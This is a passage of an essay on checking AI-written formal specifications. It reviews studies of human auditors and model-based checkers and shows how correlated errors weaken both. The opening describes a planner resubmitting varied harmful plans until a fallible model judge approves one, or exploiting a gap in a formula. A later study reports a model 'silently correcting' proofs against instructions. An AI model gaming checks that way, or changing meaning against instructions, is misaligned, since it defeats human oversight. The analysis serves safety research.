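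A planner that searches for weaknesses can exploit a model's judgment and a formula in different ways. Suppose a model judges each proposed plan and wrongly approves a given harmful one 1 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, a planner that submits 100 slightly different versions has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one approved. A formula always gives the same plan the same verdict, so resubmitting a rejected plan doesn't help. But once a planner has found a gap in the formula, it can use that gap every time. Giving the agent control of both planning and judging doesn't solve this, because its search for good plans can then favour plans that look good only because its beliefs are mistaken.

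Specifications go out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI is likely to create situations without precedent, and that developers should assume conditions will change. They are criticising testing, but the warning applies equally to a specification that people wrote with today's cases in mind. Somebody has to keep amending the specification, and has to learn about new cases from something other than accidents.

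### Doubts about formal methods

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing library Hypothesis, raises the central objection in a short talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He says he likes formal verification as one method among several, but he argues that a proof relative to a world model and a specification doesn't solve the original problem; "you've just moved it around a bit". The developer still has to convince people that the world model matches reality and that the verification is sound. He would prefer that developers spend the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

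He names the world model, but the specification belongs on the same list. The examples from mathematics strengthen his case because the world model there is perfect, since numbers behave exactly as the axioms require. Provers still solved problems that nobody had meant to pose.

Threat modelling, the alternative Hatfield-Dodds prefers, overlaps with writing a specification, because writing down its results exactly produces much of one. A planner may also propose thousands of plans a day, far more than any team could discuss, and a verifier can check all of them against those written results. His argument does rule out treating the proof as a reason to spend less effort on the threats.

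He also argues that even a small language model has far too many weights for formal tools to handle. This is a serious problem for proving things about a neural network directly, but it matters much less when the verifier checks the plans or programs the network produces. Such proofs take much less effort to produce than when he spoke. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, mentions a single project in which Claude wrote a billion lines in the proof language Rocq.

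Other doubts concern the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal checker on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The checker could rule out design errors in the software, but it couldn't guarantee a safe landing. Biology is harder still. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed that DNA synthesis machines should be required to prove that a sequence is safe for people before making it. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. AI has sped up research a lot since then, but nobody can simulate the human body, which a formula for "harmful to humans" would have to refer to.

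Alperen Keles, a software engineer, is optimistic about formal verification but worries about how people talk about it. Like Ammann, he thinks the risk now lies in the definitions and assumptions behind a proof. When proofs took years, readers could reasonably assume that experts had chosen a property worth proving, since their reputations depended on it. Even then, some verified systems had bugs despite extensive peer review. He guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and nobody has reviewed most of the properties proved about that software as carefully. He wants people to state which properties of which system they have proved instead of calling software verified.

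OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows why that matters. Lean code accompanied 290 theorems, but for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that the code verified the proof of the conjecture.

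Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety need a formal specification, or at least a formal account of what the system should optimise, so the difficulty isn't unique to their approach. This is a good reply to anyone who would train a system to maximise a score. Learning the score from people's behaviour doesn't avoid the problem. They point out that most kinds of data are compatible with many different reward functions, however much developers collect, and that people usually can't interpret the resulting function.

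The reply is weaker against an assistant that works from a plain sentence and its own judgment, because no single wrong inequality can decide every case. The assistant still has mistakes, spread through billions of weights where no reviewer can find them by reading. Guaranteed-safe AI puts the corresponding mistakes into a text that people can examine, but this helps only if they find the ten bad plans before the planner does.

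## Whether people can check what the model wrote

Level 5 specifications and ARIA's programme both rely on people to audit what AI writes. Researchers have tested people on this kind of checking several times, and most of the results are discouraging.

### Reading a formula and seeing what it allows

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people understand linear temporal logic. Two of the researchers had attended a talk on robot planning that opened with a short introduction to the logic. The introduction contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

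In the first round, 90 students on a logic course wrote and answered questions, and their wrong answers were used to identify likely misconceptions. Three more groups were then tested. The 29 researchers in the table all knew the logic already, and most worked on formal methods.

| Group | Wrong when putting a formula into English | Wrong when putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
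| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

People made about twice as many errors in writing formulas as in reading them, which is an argument for having a model write the formulas and a person read them. The most common writing error was leaving out an "always". Suppose a pump must stop when air enters the line and stay off from then on. The formula needs one "always" for the whole rule and another for staying off. Without the second, the pump may restart as soon as the air has passed.

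An auditor has to work out what behaviour a formula allows, which is harder than saying what the formula means because a reader can overlook some of that behaviour. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this skill. They showed 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, small grids on which a blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home, in some cases while avoiding stationary red players. A specification in signal temporal logic, which adds measurements and time limits to linear temporal logic, restricted how the blue team could move.

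Each participant judged 30 specifications and chose one of three answers for each:

- every plan that meets the specification wins;
- no plan can meet it;
- some plan meets it and still loses.

This task is close to judging whether a specification is sufficient. Participants got 45 per cent right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, while random guessing would have scored 33 per cent. They did fairly well on valid specifications but were usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. An auditor needs to look for a losing plan, but Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants looked for a winning one and stopped when they found it.

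Some participants saw a given specification as a raw formula, and others saw it as indented English or as a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate. Those who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were also very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

These volunteers had learned the task minutes earlier and earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and Siu and colleagues don't apply their figures directly to professional work. But the specifications were also short, with at most 49 symbols. A follow-up, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether active learning, a standard teaching method, would improve people's performance. Average accuracy was 65 per cent, and active learning made no significant difference, with or without feedback.

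### Programmers and AI-written assertions

The closest test of people reviewing a model's own drafts is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that checks a function's output, so it works as a small specification. The programmers saw short functions and judged whether each assertion GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for them was correct. An assertion was incorrect if it would reject at least one correct output.

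Participants recognised 74 per cent of the correct assertions but only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. They rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither programming experience nor practice in writing assertions predicted who would do better.

At these rates, approval by a reviewer is weak evidence. Suppose 80 per cent of a model's drafts are correct. A reviewer approves 74 per cent of those and 51 per cent of the rest, so the share of approved drafts that are correct is

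(0.80 × 0.74) / (0.80 × 0.74 + 0.20 × 0.51) ≈ 0.85.

The review raises confidence in a draft from 80 to 85 per cent. In the earlier example of a flawed rule for household robots, reviewers had to catch the flaw more than 70 per cent of the time for a written rule to do better than an agent's own judgment.

Using more reviewers helps less than it seems. If five people reviewed each draft independently, at least one would object to an incorrect draft about 97 per cent of the time. But at least one would also object to a correct draft 78 per cent of the time, and somebody would have to decide which objections were right. Reviewers also tend to miss the same errors. Only 10 per cent of programmers spotted the incorrect assertion for a function that finds the numbers two lists share. At that rate, all five reviewers would miss it 59 per cent of the time.

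Newcomb and Ochoa propose having the model explain in plain English which part of a requirement each part of its formula expresses, and drawing the formula as a timeline. Kaufman and Murali found that ordinary comments did not improve programmers' accuracy, even when they described the assertion exactly. Programmers who read comments that left out part of what the assertion required were less accurate than those who read exact comments, and more confident than those who read none. A more detailed explanation might do better, but researchers would have to measure how many mistakes readers catch. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students gave a tool's specifications good ratings for capturing what programs were meant to do, but this doesn't show that they would have noticed a bad one.

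The programmers spent about two minutes on each question. A hospital's auditors could take days, run the code and consult each other, and none of these experiments tested a team working like that.

### Soundness and completeness

A specification is sound if it rejects no correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. A sufficient specification therefore has to be complete, and a faithful one has to be both sound and complete. The incorrect assertions in Kaufman and Murali's experiment were unsound, while the capture-the-flag specifications that allowed a loss were incomplete. For a pump, an unsound specification may block a dose that the patient should have, and an incomplete one may let a planner give a fatal dose.

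Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, showed how to estimate both properties from tests, before anyone has written a program. A test is an input together with its right output. For soundness, the specification has to accept the right output of every test. For completeness, the tool changes the right outputs into wrong ones and counts how many the specification rejects:

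completeness score = wrong outputs rejected / wrong outputs tried.

One of his examples is the task of finding the numbers that two lists have in common. GPT-4 had written a specification with two conditions:

- every number in the result appears in both lists;
- no number appears in the result twice.

Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods*, had reviewed such specifications by hand and given this one their highest grade, "strong". For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the right result is [4, 5]. The last two wrong results in this table were added for illustration.

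| Result | Right? | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5 | Yes | Accepts |
| 4 | No | Accepts |
| 5 | No | Accepts |
| 6 | No | Rejects |
| 4, 5, 6 | No | Rejects |
| 4, 5, 7 | No | Rejects |

The specification is sound on this test, but it rejects only three of the five wrong results, a score of 0.6. Lahiri's tool gave it the same score. Lahiri later pointed out that even an empty list satisfies the specification, because it contains no numbers that could break either condition. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore pass verification.

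Both conditions are correct, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time will find nothing wrong. They keep wrong numbers out of the result but don't require it to include the right ones. The fix is to say that a number appears in the result if and only if it appears in both lists.

The tool found the same kind of gap in at least two other specifications with the top label. One was for finding the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, but it required only that the result be at least that large. For the list 1, 4, 9, the correct answer is 8, but the specification would also accept 1,000.

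Reviewers can get tests wrong too. One test in the collection gave the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, which made a good specification look unsound. Tests are still useful because they work independently of the proof. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), tests exposed loose specifications even where the program had passed verification, and adding cases that should fail exposed a few more problems.

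In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) checked the hand-assigned labels more thoroughly. They call a specification weak if two programs can both satisfy it and give different outputs for the same input. To prove a specification weak, they produce the second program and an input on which the two differ. One specification, for a program that counts the rungs missing from a ladder, required only that the output not be negative. A program that always returns zero satisfied it, even for a ladder that needed 462 more rungs.

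Reviewers were again much better at recognising strong specifications than at catching weak ones. Of the 218 specifications they labelled, 51 were weak, and they rated 19 of those (37 per cent) as strong. They rated only one of the 167 strong specifications as weak. Some of the 19 may be harmless, because a task can have more than one right answer. The repaired specification for shared numbers still counts as weak because it accepts both "4, 5" and "5, 4".

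### Asking about cases instead of formulas

A completeness score depends on knowing which outputs are wrong, and only the user can say what he wanted. TiCoder, a tool from Microsoft Research and two universities, asks him about concrete cases. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe how it works:

1. The user describes a program in ordinary language.
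2. A model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests.
3. The tool runs every test on every candidate and picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly.
4. The user says whether the test shows what he wants, and the tool discards the candidates that disagree with him.
5. The tool repeats this with the remaining candidates.

For the task of finding the numbers two lists share, Lahiri gives the example of asking whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should produce 2, 2. A user who says no has decided, without reading any code, that each number should appear only once. A question is most useful when it splits the candidates evenly. If three of six candidates pass a test, either answer removes three, whereas a five-to-one split will often remove only one.

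Fifteen programmers, nine of them from academia, tried three short tasks, each of which was to find the one correct program among five. Every participant did one task without help, one with two yes-or-no questions from TiCoder and one with a version of TiCoder that asked them to supply the right output. They succeeded 40 per cent of the time without help and 84 per cent with yes-or-no questions. The tasks took no longer, and participants reported much less mental effort.

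Having fewer programs to choose from explains only a small part of this. Right answers left three or four of the five programs, so random guessing would have succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent. The tests probably also helped people understand the task and gave them something to try on the remaining programs.

When participants had to supply the output, they succeeded 64 per cent of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on having no help. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0, so the answer for 1, 2, 4, 6 is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out said 3, which made the tool discard the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it. So a model can influence an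 answer by how it asks the question. A nurse who sees "50 mg, acceptable?" may think less about the dose than one who has to name a limit.

The study was small, and its participants chose programs, not specifications. Prasad, Austen and colleagues applied a similar method to formal specifications in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. Their tool, PICK, usually generates about four candidate formulas and asks the user to judge cases on which they differ. It drops a formula only after two judgments go against it, so that one mistake doesn't eliminate the correct formula. For text patterns and rules about who may access what, people were significantly more accurate with PICK than when they inspected the candidates directly. For linear temporal logic, PICK enabled novices to do as well as people with training.

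PICK can also end with no formula left, either because none of the candidates fits or because the user's verdicts conflict, as a hospital committee's might about a dying woman's pain. Prasad and colleagues count this as a success, because a user who had asked for only one formula would probably have accepted it.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) builds a formula from a teacher's verdicts on cases. The method found the right formula for every benchmark problem with few questions, but it has not yet been studied with human users.

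### The clause that isn't there

People are better at judging cases than formulas, but in these tools software chooses most of the cases, by finding ones on which the model's drafts disagree. If four drafts for a drug pump set daily limits between 40 and 60 mg, the tool will show the hospital a case in which a patient receives 50 mg in a day. If none of the drafts makes an exception for dying patients, they won't disagree about whether to make one, so the tool has no basis for choosing a case that tests it. The hospital's answers will then confirm a rule that lacks the exception.

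More drafts help only if some of them include the exception. If a model includes it in one draft out of ten, the chance that at least one draft has it is 34 per cent with four drafts and 88 per cent with twenty. If the model never mentions dying patients, more drafts will not bring the question to users' attention. PICK lets users add their own cases, which works for anything they already have in mind. Its designers also suggest adding candidates based on mistakes that people are known to make.

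Reviewers who audit the formula itself face a similar difficulty, because they can compare a wrong clause with the requirement, but a missing clause leaves them nothing to compare. In a follow-up to Kaufman and Murali's experiment, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked, and they often matched an assertion with the description of the function clause by clause, which can reveal an omission. In the main experiment, one assertion left out the description's requirement that three numbers all be integers, and 75 per cent of the programmers recognised that the assertion was wrong.

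They could do so because the description mentioned integers. The sentence "the infusion pump must not give a dangerous dose" doesn't mention daily totals, dying patients or visitors who press the button. A reviewer who compares the draft with that sentence will find that they match.

Experts miss such gaps in real systems too. IronFleet is a verified program for running a service across many computers. Silva and colleagues recount how other researchers found that its specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once. In a pump, that gap could allow a second dose. IronFleet did carry out each request exactly once, but when the researchers removed its protection against duplicate requests, the faulty version still passed verification.

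None of these experiments removed one clause and made another wrong in the same specification, so they don't show how much harder omissions are to find than errors. The capture-the-flag study comes closest, since people did worst on the specifications that were too loose.

One remedy is to show people a case that the missing clause would have ruled out, as the program that always answers zero does for the ladder. A hospital could use a solver to find the day with the largest total dose that a draft allows. If the draft limits only single doses, the solver would return a day with hundreds of milligrams, and any nurse would object. But this works only if somebody thinks to ask about the total. Similarly, somebody would have to think of visitors before searching for the day on which a visitor presses the button most often.

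## Checking drafts with other models

Models can also check drafts. They cost little and can reread a long specification every time somebody changes a clause. The simplest check is to show a model the requirement and the formula and ask whether they mean the same thing. Researchers have tried to improve on this by translating the formula back into English before comparing it with the requirement, and by comparing many drafts of the same requirement with each other. Neither method helps much when the checking model misunderstands a point in the same way as the drafting model.

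### Describing a formula without seeing the requirement

A model that has just read "sort this list" expects the formula to describe sorting and tends to conclude that it does, even if the formula would accept an empty list every time. To reduce this bias, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, split the job between two models:

1. One model reads the formula but not the requirement, and describes in plain English what the formula guarantees. This is back-translation.
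2. Another model, the judge, reads the requirement and the description but not the formula. It decides whether they promise the same thing and, if they don't, names the difference.

In one test, the requirement was to remove the front element of a list, but a wrong index in the formula removed the last element instead. The back-translation described a result containing every element except the last. The judge could then compare two English sentences, and a mismatch between "front" and "last" is much easier to notice than a misplaced "− 1".

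Back-translation would turn a draft infusion pump specification that limits only single doses into "no single dose exceeds 10 mg". The judge compares this with "the infusion pump must not give a dangerous dose". To object, it has to consider the daily total without being prompted. So back-translation makes the formula's content plain, but the judge still has to work out independently what the hospital meant.

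Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formula. The pairs came from textbook programs with specifications in Dafny, and from competition mathematics in the proof languages Lean, Isabelle and Rocq. The formula was faithful to the requirement in 1,854 pairs. The other 1,380 were damaged versions of correct pairs, for example with a condition loosened or a theorem replaced by its negation. All the damaged Dafny specifications still passed verification.

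A judge could do well on such a test just by noticing that somebody had edited the formula. The researchers therefore also edited 1,029 of the faithful formulas without changing their meaning, for example by adding a double negation. Each score below is the average of the percentage of faithful pairs that a method accepts and the percentage of unfaithful pairs that it rejects, so guessing would score 50.

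| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call that sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same call with a list of hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in every row, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the back-translations. The hints list harmless rewordings and common kinds of error. Because claimcheck's judge also gets these hints, the middle row is the fairer comparison, and claimcheck gains 4.2 to 6.0 points over it.

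Most of that gain comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck rejected 88.4 per cent of the unfaithful formulas and the single call with hints rejected 95.9 per cent, so claimcheck let through nearly three times as many. Someone checking a safety specification might therefore prefer the single call with hints, even though its overall score was lower. On Dafny, by contrast, claimcheck caught slightly more unfaithful formulas and raised fewer false alarms.

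The judge caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the unfaithful formulas when the model that wrote the back-translation was given the requirement, so withholding it seems to matter. Presumably the model's descriptions of the formulas drifted towards the requirement.

The gain also depends on how good the judge is. Amster and colleagues repeated the test with three other judges, using a version of claimcheck that also shows the judge the formula. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on Lean rose from 54.7, barely better than guessing, to 82.2. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge, already scored between 91.4 and 94.8 in a single call. With the hints, its single call came within a point of claimcheck in every language and was slightly ahead in two. On the three proof languages, even its plain single call beat claimcheck with Sonnet as the judge. Using a strong model as the judge may therefore help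 more than adding a back-translation step, though nobody has tested the better version of claimcheck with Gemini.

These scores are weak evidence of how well a judge would catch a drafting model's own mistakes. Fixed rules or the builders of an earlier benchmark put the errors into these formulas, and many are crude. In Isabelle, 92 per cent of the unfaithful statements are plain negations of the right one. None of the errors came from a model misreading the requirement, so the scores don't show whether a judge would share such a misreading. Amster and colleagues mention an earlier comparison, Mathesis, that did use statements a model had written and people had labelled. DeepSeek-V3 alone did all the work in that comparison, and back-translation scored 0.65 against 0.85 for direct comparison, on a scale from 0 to 1.

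In *LeanSide* (2026), a model translates each step of a student's mathematical proof into Lean and back. Experts judged the Lean translations of 40 of 1,155 steps unfaithful. In three of those, the back-translation was wrong too, so a back-translation does not always describe a faulty translation accurately. The model mistranslated 18 per cent of the steps where the student had made a mistake and 2 per cent of the correct ones. In 12 cases the student's step would not compile in Lean, and the model corrected the mathematics to make it compile, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

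*FaithformBench* (2026) calls this "silent correction" and detects it by giving a model a false statement to formalize, then trying to prove the formal version. If the proof succeeds, the model must have changed the meaning. The test gives few false alarms, but it misses changes that leave the statement false. It also requires knowing beforehand that the original is false, which is possible in mathematics but has no obvious equivalent for a hospital's wishes.

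### What survives a round trip

A model can also formalize the back-translation. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, have a model turn a rule into a formula, the formula into English and the English into a second formula. A solver then decides whether the two formulas are equivalent, so the final comparison doesn't depend on a model's judgment. They tried this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. By a separate measure, the meaning of rules that failed the test had drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much as that of rules that passed.

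Failing the round trip is therefore a useful warning, but Amrollahi and colleagues say that passing doesn't establish faithfulness, because the two formulas can agree while neither matches the original text. This can easily happen with the pump. A model reads "dangerous dose" as a single dose above 10 mg, and its formula is translated back into English as "no single dose exceeds 10 mg". Almost any model will turn that clear sentence into the same formula. The first translation removed the vagueness, and the round trip tests only the later translations.

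Hall and Eiers used the round trip on real requirements in VERIMED, their system for medical devices. All 64 dialysis requirements passed, although separate drafts of 12 of them had differed in meaning. Of 144 requirements for a patient-controlled analgesia pump, 135 passed at the first attempt and the other nine passed after one repair. The mismatches included lost "else" branches, which specify what to do when a condition does not hold. Hall and Eiers treat the round trip as one of several incomplete signals and concede that none of them measures whether a specification matches what people intended.

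VERIMED also uses a solver to look for faults in a whole set of requirements. One dialysis rule requires the machine to stop the blood pump and sound an alarm if venous pressure falls below a lower limit. Another states that the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg above that limit. In the formal version, the second rule makes the alarm rule pointless, since the pressure can never fall low enough to trigger it. The solver can find this conflict. But an alarm is most useful when something happens that never should, so an engineer has to decide whether "always" describes a fact about patients or a duty of the machine.

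Such checks don't reveal a rule that is wrong but consistent with the others. Hall and Eiers made 64 faulty versions of the 64 requirements, each with one altered rule, and all of them were still consistent. In one version, the altered rule required the opposite of the original response when the dialysis fluid was too cold. VERIMED detected 63 of the faults, but only by comparing each altered rule with a formal version of the original. A hospital checking a new draft has no correct version to compare it with.

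### Ordering drafts by strength

Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, make use of disagreement among drafts instead of trying to remove it. They want a sufficient specification, and they tested their method on safety rules for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing provider. It works in five steps:

1. A model drafts the requirement ten times.
2. A solver groups the drafts that have the same meaning and orders the groups by strength. Draft *u* is stronger than draft *v* if *v* accepts everything that *u* accepts, and more besides. The resulting diagram is an entailment graph.
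3. The search begins with the strongest drafts. For each possible step from *u* to a weaker draft *v*, the solver writes a formula for the extra cases: *v* and not *u*.
4. A judging model decides whether all these extra cases meet the requirement. It answers five times, and the search moves to *v* only if a majority of the answers are yes.
5. When no further step passes, the search returns the weakest draft or drafts it has reached.

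Suppose one draft for the pump limits every patient to 40 mg a day, and a weaker one allows dying patients 60 mg. The extra cases are days when a dying patient receives more than 40 mg but no more than 60. The judge has to consider only those days, which is a much narrower task than deciding whether a page of formulas captures the word "dangerous".

If the judge wrongly refuses the step, the specification stays stricter than necessary and the dying woman may stay in pain. If it wrongly accepts the step, the specification allows a dose that the hospital would forbid. Only a wrong acceptance can make the specification insufficient, so the method treats doubt as a refusal.

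One AWS rule requires all methods in an API Gateway stage to have logging enabled. API Gateway passes requests from other programs to an application. A stage is one deployed version of the interface, and its methods are the kinds of request it accepts. Three of the ten drafts required that the stage have at least one method and that every method be logged. Four required only that any methods it had be logged, so a stage with no methods would pass. The remaining three were weaker still.

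| Stage | Methods exist and all are logged | If methods exist, all are logged |
|---|---|---|
| Has methods, all logged | Accepts | Accepts |
| Has methods, one not logged | Rejects | Rejects |
| Has no methods | Rejects | Accepts |

The two versions differ only on a stage with no methods. A majority vote would choose the if-then version, which appeared in four drafts. The judging model kept the stricter version because nothing in the rule or its context allowed an empty stage to count as compliant. AWS treats a stage without logging as a violation, so the stricter version was correct.

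A similar search in the opposite direction looks for the strongest draft that the requirement certainly guarantees. Here that is the if-then version, because the wording doesn't require any method to exist. The drafts leave open the cases that fall between the results of the two searches. For the logging rule, these cases all raise the question of whether a stage with no methods should pass, which an engineer can answer without reading a formula.

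### Twenty disputed rules and forty-four undisputed ones

Acar and Goldweber applied the method to 64 rules for AWS resources. The ten drafts all agreed on 44 rules and conflicted on the other 20. An expert graded the choices on those 20. Universal Self-Consistency, one of the methods they compared, has a model read all the drafts and pick the most consistent one. The method in the last row uses the same judge as the entailment graph but applies it to each whole draft separately.

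| Method | Matched the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | Rejected every draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Same judge without the graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Avoiding unsafe choices is not hard in itself, since a formula that required all ten drafts at once would be safe whenever any one of them was. The 18 choices that also matched the expert's formula are more impressive. The last row suggests that narrow questions helped the judge considerably. Without the graph, the judge sometimes accepted a weak draft while rejecting a stronger one that implied it.

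With only 20 cases, however, the difference between no unsafe choices and two could easily be luck. A method that made an unsafe choice 14 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance of making none in 20 cases.

The 44 undisputed rules are more worrying, because ten drafts can all contain the same mistake. Acar and Goldweber deployed compliant and non-compliant templates to AWS to establish what the rules meant in practice, but they report accuracy only for the 20 disputed rules. Their method also could not catch a shared error in the other 44. When all the drafts mean the same thing, the graph has no steps for the judging model to assess, and the program assumed the strongest drafts were safe without checking them.

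The drafts' agreement also depended partly on the prompt. In a larger study, Acar and Goldweber made two altered versions of each rule, for 192 statements in total, and asked for ten different formalizations in a single prompt. Of the 176 statements that produced valid drafts, 152 (86 per cent) had conflicting ones, compared with 31 per cent in the earlier study. The setup differed in other ways too. For example, the model no longer received background information about each rule. Still, a hospital told that ten drafts agree should ask whether the model was prompted to produce different ones.

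A model reviewed the method's choices for the 152 disputed statements and flagged 13, and people confirmed that all 13 were too weak. In ten cases, none of the drafts was strict enough. The method should have reported that it had no safe formula, but it returned a weak one because the program didn't check its starting points. The other three were errors by the judging model. Acar and Goldweber count the ten as abstentions, which gives 149 safe choices out of 152, but the count falls to 139 if it is based on what the program actually returned. Both figures are upper limits, since nobody inspected the choices that the reviewing model had passed.

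A reasonable reader might make the same three errors. Two concerned a rule that encryption must be set to "ENABLED". The judge also allowed "enabled" because the rule didn't mention capital letters, but AWS doesn't recognise the lower-case word, so the data could travel unencrypted. The third error concerned a rule that set a condition for code written directly into a template and added "(Node.js and Python only)". The judge took the brackets to mean that the rule didn't apply to other languages, but AWS doesn't allow such code in other languages at all.

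### Whose reading the guarantee covers

Acar and Goldweber prove that the result is sufficient if every step the judge accepts is correct, and they have checked the proof in Lean. This holds even if the drafts are poor, because a search that starts properly will reject them all. They tested the judge on the 20 disputed rules, treating the expert's formula as the true meaning. Of the 30 steps the judge had accepted, a solver could settle 23, and 22 of those were correct.

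But as Acar and Goldweber point out, a judge might answer consistently according to a reading of the requirement that its writers didn't intend. The guarantee then holds for the judge's reading. If the judge rates 60 mg a day as acceptable for dying patients, the method can certify a formula that allows that dose, even if the hospital disagrees.

One model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the drafts, judged the steps and reviewed the results of the larger study. Acar and Goldweber warn that it could misread a statement in the same way each time. In the smaller study, the drafting model and the judge also shared a background document that a model had written, so any error in it would have reached both. The judge gave the same answer all five times for 86 per cent of the steps, but Acar and Goldweber rightly call this weak evidence that its answers were correct, because a model can repeat a mistake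 as reliably as a correct answer.

This is a serious weakness for a value gap, such as how much risk a dying patient may accept, because the same learned sense of what matters would shape both the list of candidate limits and the choice among them. The graph does make the choice easier to see, since it shows the exact cases that separate one limit from the next. A hospital could have a doctor judge the steps that depend on values and leave the model to judge those that depend only on wording or facts.

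### What shared errors cost

Suppose 10 per cent of drafts are wrong and a checker catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones. If the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the drafting model's, 1 per cent of all drafts are wrong and still pass. Now suppose the checker shares half of the drafting model's misreadings and never catches those. They make up 5 per cent of all drafts. Of the other 5 per cent, it misses a tenth, so 5.5 per cent of drafts are wrong and pass. In general, if *w* is the share of drafts that are wrong, *s* the share of those errors that the checker also makes, and *c* the share of the rest that it catches, the share of drafts that are wrong and pass is

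*w* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)].

| Misreadings the checker shares | Catches 90% of the rest | Catches 99% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1% |
| A quarter | 3.25% | 2.58% |
| Half | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| Three quarters | 7.75% | 7.53% |

The better checker cuts the remaining errors by a factor of ten if it shares none of the drafting model's misreadings, but makes a hardly noticeable difference if it shares half of them. In that case, adding more checkers with the same misreadings can't bring the remaining errors below 5 per cent.

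An error rate of 10 per cent is not too pessimistic. Amster and colleagues mention a benchmark for generating verified programs. Its builders reviewed the specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were poor translations of the task.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the failures were strongly correlated. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) explains that programmers who share a training background or reference materials tend to misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. Language models are trained on far more shared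 text than any two teams of programmers have read.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30 per cent. Changing the model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. Each problem was stated precisely and had one correct behaviour, so these shared failures arose even without ambiguity. A vague safety requirement would add another source of shared failure.

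More capable models may make fewer errors but share more of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different developers. Part of the agreement is probably because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But for someone who relies on a checker, a plausible error is just as harmful as one that two models learned from the same text.

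Kim and colleagues also had some models mark the others' answers. The marking models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, because they accepted any wrong answer they would have given too. They underrated more accurate models. If a hospital saved money by using a weak model to check a strong model's draft, the checker might therefore reject correct clauses and accept errors that both models make.

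Several studies have estimated how much a panel of model judges is worth. If the errors of any two judges have an average correlation ρ, a panel of *n* judges provides roughly as much evidence as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

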